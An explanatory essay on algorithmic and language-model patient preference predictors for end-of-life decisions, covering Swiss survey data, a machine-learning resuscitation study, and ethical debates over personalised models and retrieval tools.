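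Meier and colleagues studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose partners had taken the same survey. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. But 27.3 per cent were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, and others said they had no idea.

Partners did better when asked whether the other person would want doctors to prolong their life if they were very unlikely to regain their mental capacity, and 81.3 per cent were right. However, 94.6 per cent of the people in the study said no, so predicting "no" for everyone would have beaten the partners by 13 percentage points. It would also have been wrong about all of the roughly 5 in 100 people who did want the treatment, some of whom their partners may have recognised.

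### Inferring wishes from similar people

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of such a rule, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. For a patient who could no longer answer, a statistical model would then estimate the probability of each choice from the answers of similar people. Rid and Wendler suggested that the estimate could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that applied unless the surrogate objected, or serve as a strong default that only a compelling reason could override.

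Swiss data suggest what such a model could learn. In *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 1,430 people aged 58 or over, of whom 58.6 per cent wanted resuscitation. Other things being equal, women were 11.2 percentage points less likely to want it than men. Compared with people under 65, those aged 65 to 74 were 10.1 points less likely to want it, and those aged 75 or over were 20.4 points less likely. These differences imply roughly the following shares wanting resuscitation.

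| Age | Men who want resuscitation | Women who want resuscitation |
|---|---|---|
| 58–64 | 76% | 64% |
| 65–74 | 65% | 54% |
| 75 or over | 55% | 44% |

A predictor that used only age and sex would predict "yes" for everyone except women aged 75 or over. It would be right about 61 per cent of the time, only 2 percentage points more than if it predicted "yes" for everyone.

Even that small gain could do harm. Among the oldest women, the predictor would be right about the 56 per cent who would refuse resuscitation, but would also recommend letting the other 44 per cent die against their wishes. Suppose this mistake is three times as bad as resuscitating someone who didn't want it. Doctors should then withhold resuscitation only if the chance that the patient would refuse it is above 75 per cent. The chance isn't that high for any group in the table, so knowing a patient's age and sex shouldn't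 change what the doctors do. The threshold depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other, and patients disagree about that. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it can't show whether following a predictor would leave patients better off.

### The first machine-learning test

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working version from the answers of 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey. They predicted only whether a person would say they wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used information likely to be in a patient's electronic health record, and a third, personalised model also used richer information about the person's preferences. According to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast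 episode about the study, this richer information included how much people minded being a burden or dying alone, how often they prayed and how lonely they were.

The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

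The simplest baseline, predicting the majority answer for everyone, would have been right 58.6 per cent of the time in the overlapping sample that Vilpert and colleagues used. The best model was about 12 points better and made almost 30 per cent fewer mistakes, but it was still wrong for about 29 people in every 100.

The partners were a weaker comparison than they sound. Code & Cure put their accuracy at around 58 per cent, slightly below the majority rule's. If 58 per cent were right and 27 per cent wrong, as in Meier's similar sample, about 15 per cent must have said they didn't know. Among those who gave an answer, about 68 per cent were right, the same as in the 2006 review. The 58 per cent figure treats "I don't know" the same as a confident wrong answer, though at a bedside admitting to not knowing would be much more useful.

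It is less clear how much the personal information helped. The podcast's presenters put the demographic model above 60 per cent and the personalised one above 70, but "above 60" could mean 61 or 69. They also reported that age and sex were more predictive than people's stated values.

The models may also have learned preferences that people would have changed if they had been better informed. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which also studied older people in Switzerland, found that those who overestimated survival rates were more likely to want to be resuscitated. If some of them said yes only because they overestimated their chances, a model that correctly predicts "yes" has predicted their stated preference but not their informed one.

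### A right answer for the wrong reason

Some critics, including the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, would object to the Patient Preference Predictor even if it were always right.

1. Respecting a patient who can no longer decide means being guided by her own values and reasons.
2. A prediction from group data would be the same for anyone with the same characteristics, whatever their reasons.
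3. So the prediction doesn't rest on her own reasons, even if it is correct.
4. So a surrogate who simply follows it doesn't respect her, even if she gets the treatment she would have chosen.

Sharadin compares the predictor's output to what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. If only ten of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid, a randomly chosen spectator almost certainly sneaked in. Most people would still think it wrong for a court to fine him on that basis, because the evidence is not about what he did. Similarly, the fact that most women of 80 would refuse resuscitation has nothing to do with what a particular woman of 80 believed.

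The comparison is weaker than it first seems, because a court that lacks evidence can let the spectator go, but a hospital has no neutral option. If doctors resuscitate every patient whose wishes they don't know, they aren't relying on each patient's own reasons either. The same is true of a son who assumes that his mother wants what he would want.

Patients may also care more about the result than about how others reach it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to help with decisions if a car accident left them unable to decide. Of these, 78.9 per cent said yes and 15.2 per cent said no. Supporters thought it would make them more likely to get the treatment they wanted, or would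 make the decision easier for their families. If a patient wanted her family to use the most accurate method available, they respect one of her wishes by using it.

This is a good reply for patients who said yes, but it doesn't justify using a predictor for the 15 per cent who said no. If a patient never expressed a view, her family would have to guess which group she belonged to. The obvious solution is to ask people in advance whether they would want a predictor, which is much easier to answer than what they would want in every possible emergency.

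In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues also question how much reasons matter. If a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma when his chance of full recovery was below 25 per cent, knowing this helps his family even if they never learn why. The example shows that a prediction can be useful without reasons, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who say that something is missing even when the prediction is right.

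Funer and Hempeler use an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. An advance directive is evidence of what a patient wants, but it is also a decision she has made, much as signing a contract does more than show that someone wants the deal. A prediction, however accurate, cannot be her decision. This is a strong reason to put directives ahead of predictions, but it is no reason to prefer a less accurate guess to a more accurate one when there is no directive.

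### Training a model on the patient's own writing

A predictor could answer the objection from respect more directly by using the patient's own words. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) on material specific to the patient, such as emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. The family could then ask the model what the patient would want. They argued that the model's predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons and values more directly than predictions from group data.

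Nobody has yet tested a full version of this system. Its supporters cite Park's digital twins, which matched people's actual answers only 69 per cent of the time, about as often as surrogates are right. The supporters describe the twins as about 85 per cent accurate, and therefore much better than most surrogates, but the twins and surrogates were tested on very different questions.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for the proposal.

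1. Either the patient's records contain personal evidence that bears on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, the family and doctors can read that evidence for themselves, so they don't need the model.
3. If they don't, the model has to fall back on patterns it learned from other people, so it is no more personal than the predictor it was meant to replace.
4. So the model is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

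Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent and serious and that she wrote it to someone she trusted. Fine-tuning loses these details, and nobody can reliably trace the model's answer back to the message.

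In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, but the model still gives an answer. It might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and assumed the same of her. If it answers in Alice's style, her family may believe they are hearing her wishes.

Marchegiani considers a third version the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often said she agreed. She recently told a friend she had doubts but hid them from her family because she feared their judgement. The model would probably repeat the older view because it appears far more often in her records.

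### A tool that finds what the patient said

Nobody has time to read decades of a patient's messages while the patient is in intensive care, so Marchegiani proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would use vector search, which represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and compares the lists. If a doctor asked whether the patient would want life support, the tool would find the passages closest in meaning to the question and show them word for word, with dates and links to the originals, under headings for and against treatment. The family and doctors would decide how much weight to give each passage.

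Retrieving passages from Alice's own statements has a clear advantage over simulating her, since the family can check whether the evidence exists. If there is none, the tool can return nothing or a few plainly irrelevant passages. Her recent doubts can also appear alongside her many older statements.

The tool can expose private information. A search for Alice's views on life support might show her parents that she had an affair, or reveal what a friend told her in confidence. A fine-tuned model might reveal such things only indirectly. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

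Sorting the passages also requires interpretation, not just retrieval. Marchegiani's example of the tool's output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, but many people want doctors to do everything possible to save them and are willing to donate their organs if that fails. It lists her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for treatment. That makes sense only if religious people tend to want more treatment, which is a generalisation about a group. In the Swiss survey, people who prayed at least sometimes were only 5.6 percentage points more likely to want resuscitation, so the remark should count for very little.

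### When no single remark settles it

The dilemma is most convincing when the record contains either a clear answer or nothing. Marchegiani also counts remarks about risk or religion as relevant evidence, but these rarely settle a medical decision by themselves, so someone still has to combine them.

Suppose a patient's records contain five clues, such as a comment about a grandmother's stroke and a refusal of an earlier operation. Each clue is twice as common among people who would refuse resuscitation as among people who would want it. Before anyone looks at the records, the chance that she would refuse is about 41 per cent, as in the Swiss survey, or odds of about 0.7 to 1. If the clues are independent, each one doubles the odds. After five, the odds are about 22 to 1, or a chance of about 96 per cent. A family that read the same records might reasonably feel that none of the five clues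 proved anything.

In such a case the model is both necessary and helpful. The records contain personal evidence, but the family also needs to know how strongly each clue predicts what the patient would choose, and they can learn that only from data about other people. The comparisons of experts with formulas suggest that people often combine this kind of evidence badly, and a frightened family may do worse than most.

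*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4 could predict the choices of 50 artificial patients, created from real choices by people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's choices between treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost, and had to predict 20 others. Together, the 28 choices may show how the patient weighs a longer life against a healthier one, though none directly gives the answer to a new choice.

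The calculation with five clues can also go wrong. If the patient made all five remarks in one conversation after a sad film, they may be worth little more than a single clue, and the chance that she would refuse is then only about 59 per cent. A friend who remembered the evening would know to discount the remarks. A model that treated them as independent would be far too confident, for much the same reason that a fine-tuned model might count Alice's hundreds of old statements and overlook her recent doubts.

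Combining the two tools would deal with much of this. The search tool could find the passages, and a statistical model could estimate how much each one should change the prediction. The family could then remove a joke, merge five remarks into one or add something they remembered. Earp and colleagues similarly suggest that a predictor could cite an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Such a citation is useful only if the email is real, so the system should link to it and not just describe it.

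### Whether every prediction is about a group

The bioethicist Heidi Mertes argues more generally that AI can draw only probable conclusions about groups, so calling its predictions personal is misleading. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who both worked on the Swiss test, had raised a related worry that a fine-tuned model might return to the views most common in its original training data.

Earp and colleagues regard that tendency as a technical problem. Developers can choose how strongly the patient's own material changes the model, and only tests will show how well this works. They also reject the demand for certainty, because no surrogate can meet it and doctors routinely use treatments without fully knowing why they work.

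These replies defend the use of uncertain predictions, but they leave it somewhat unclear what makes a prediction personal. Even someone who reads Alice's message to her friend relies on the generalisation that people who write such things seriously usually mean them, so avoiding generalisations can't be what makes a prediction personal. The reference class problem also remains, because someone has to decide which facts about Alice should count.

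A more useful test is how much the prediction depends on the patient's own record. Suppose a model with no information about a patient gives a 59 per cent chance that she would want resuscitation, and 61 per cent once it is given ten years of her emails. The prediction is then based almost entirely on other people, even if it sounds like her. If the emails move the figure to 15 per cent, the model is using something specific to her, and the family should ask to see what it is. Showing both figures would remove much of the false impression that worries Marchegiani. A change would still not prove that the model had interpreted the emails correctly, so researchers would also need to check whether such changes made predictions more accurate for people who could still say what they wanted.

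### Checking the prediction in time

Researchers usually test surrogates and predictors by asking healthy people about imaginary situations, because decisions made for real patients are hard to check. If a patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the decision was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide and, where possible, asking them again afterwards.

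Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that a predictor should look for the treatment that best fits a patient's values, even if she would have chosen another. Someone terrified of needles might refuse a drip that would save her life, even though she badly wants to live. A model trained on her past choices could correctly predict the refusal and so give the wrong advice. But if the model is allowed to recommend something she wouldn't have chosen, its designers need another way to tell when it is right, and nobody has a good one yet.

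People can do much of this checking themselves while they can still answer. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. If the draft included a refusal of resuscitation, she could change it to say that she would want resuscitation now but not if she had advanced dementia. Her family would then have her own decision to follow, and the developers would learn where the model had been wrong.

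Attempts to persuade people to plan ahead have had limited success for decades. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. A draft might help because correcting a page takes less effort than writing one. But people may also approve a well-written draft without thinking about it, as some may have done with the values cards. The system could guard against this by asking its owner a few of the most important questions before showing her its predictions.
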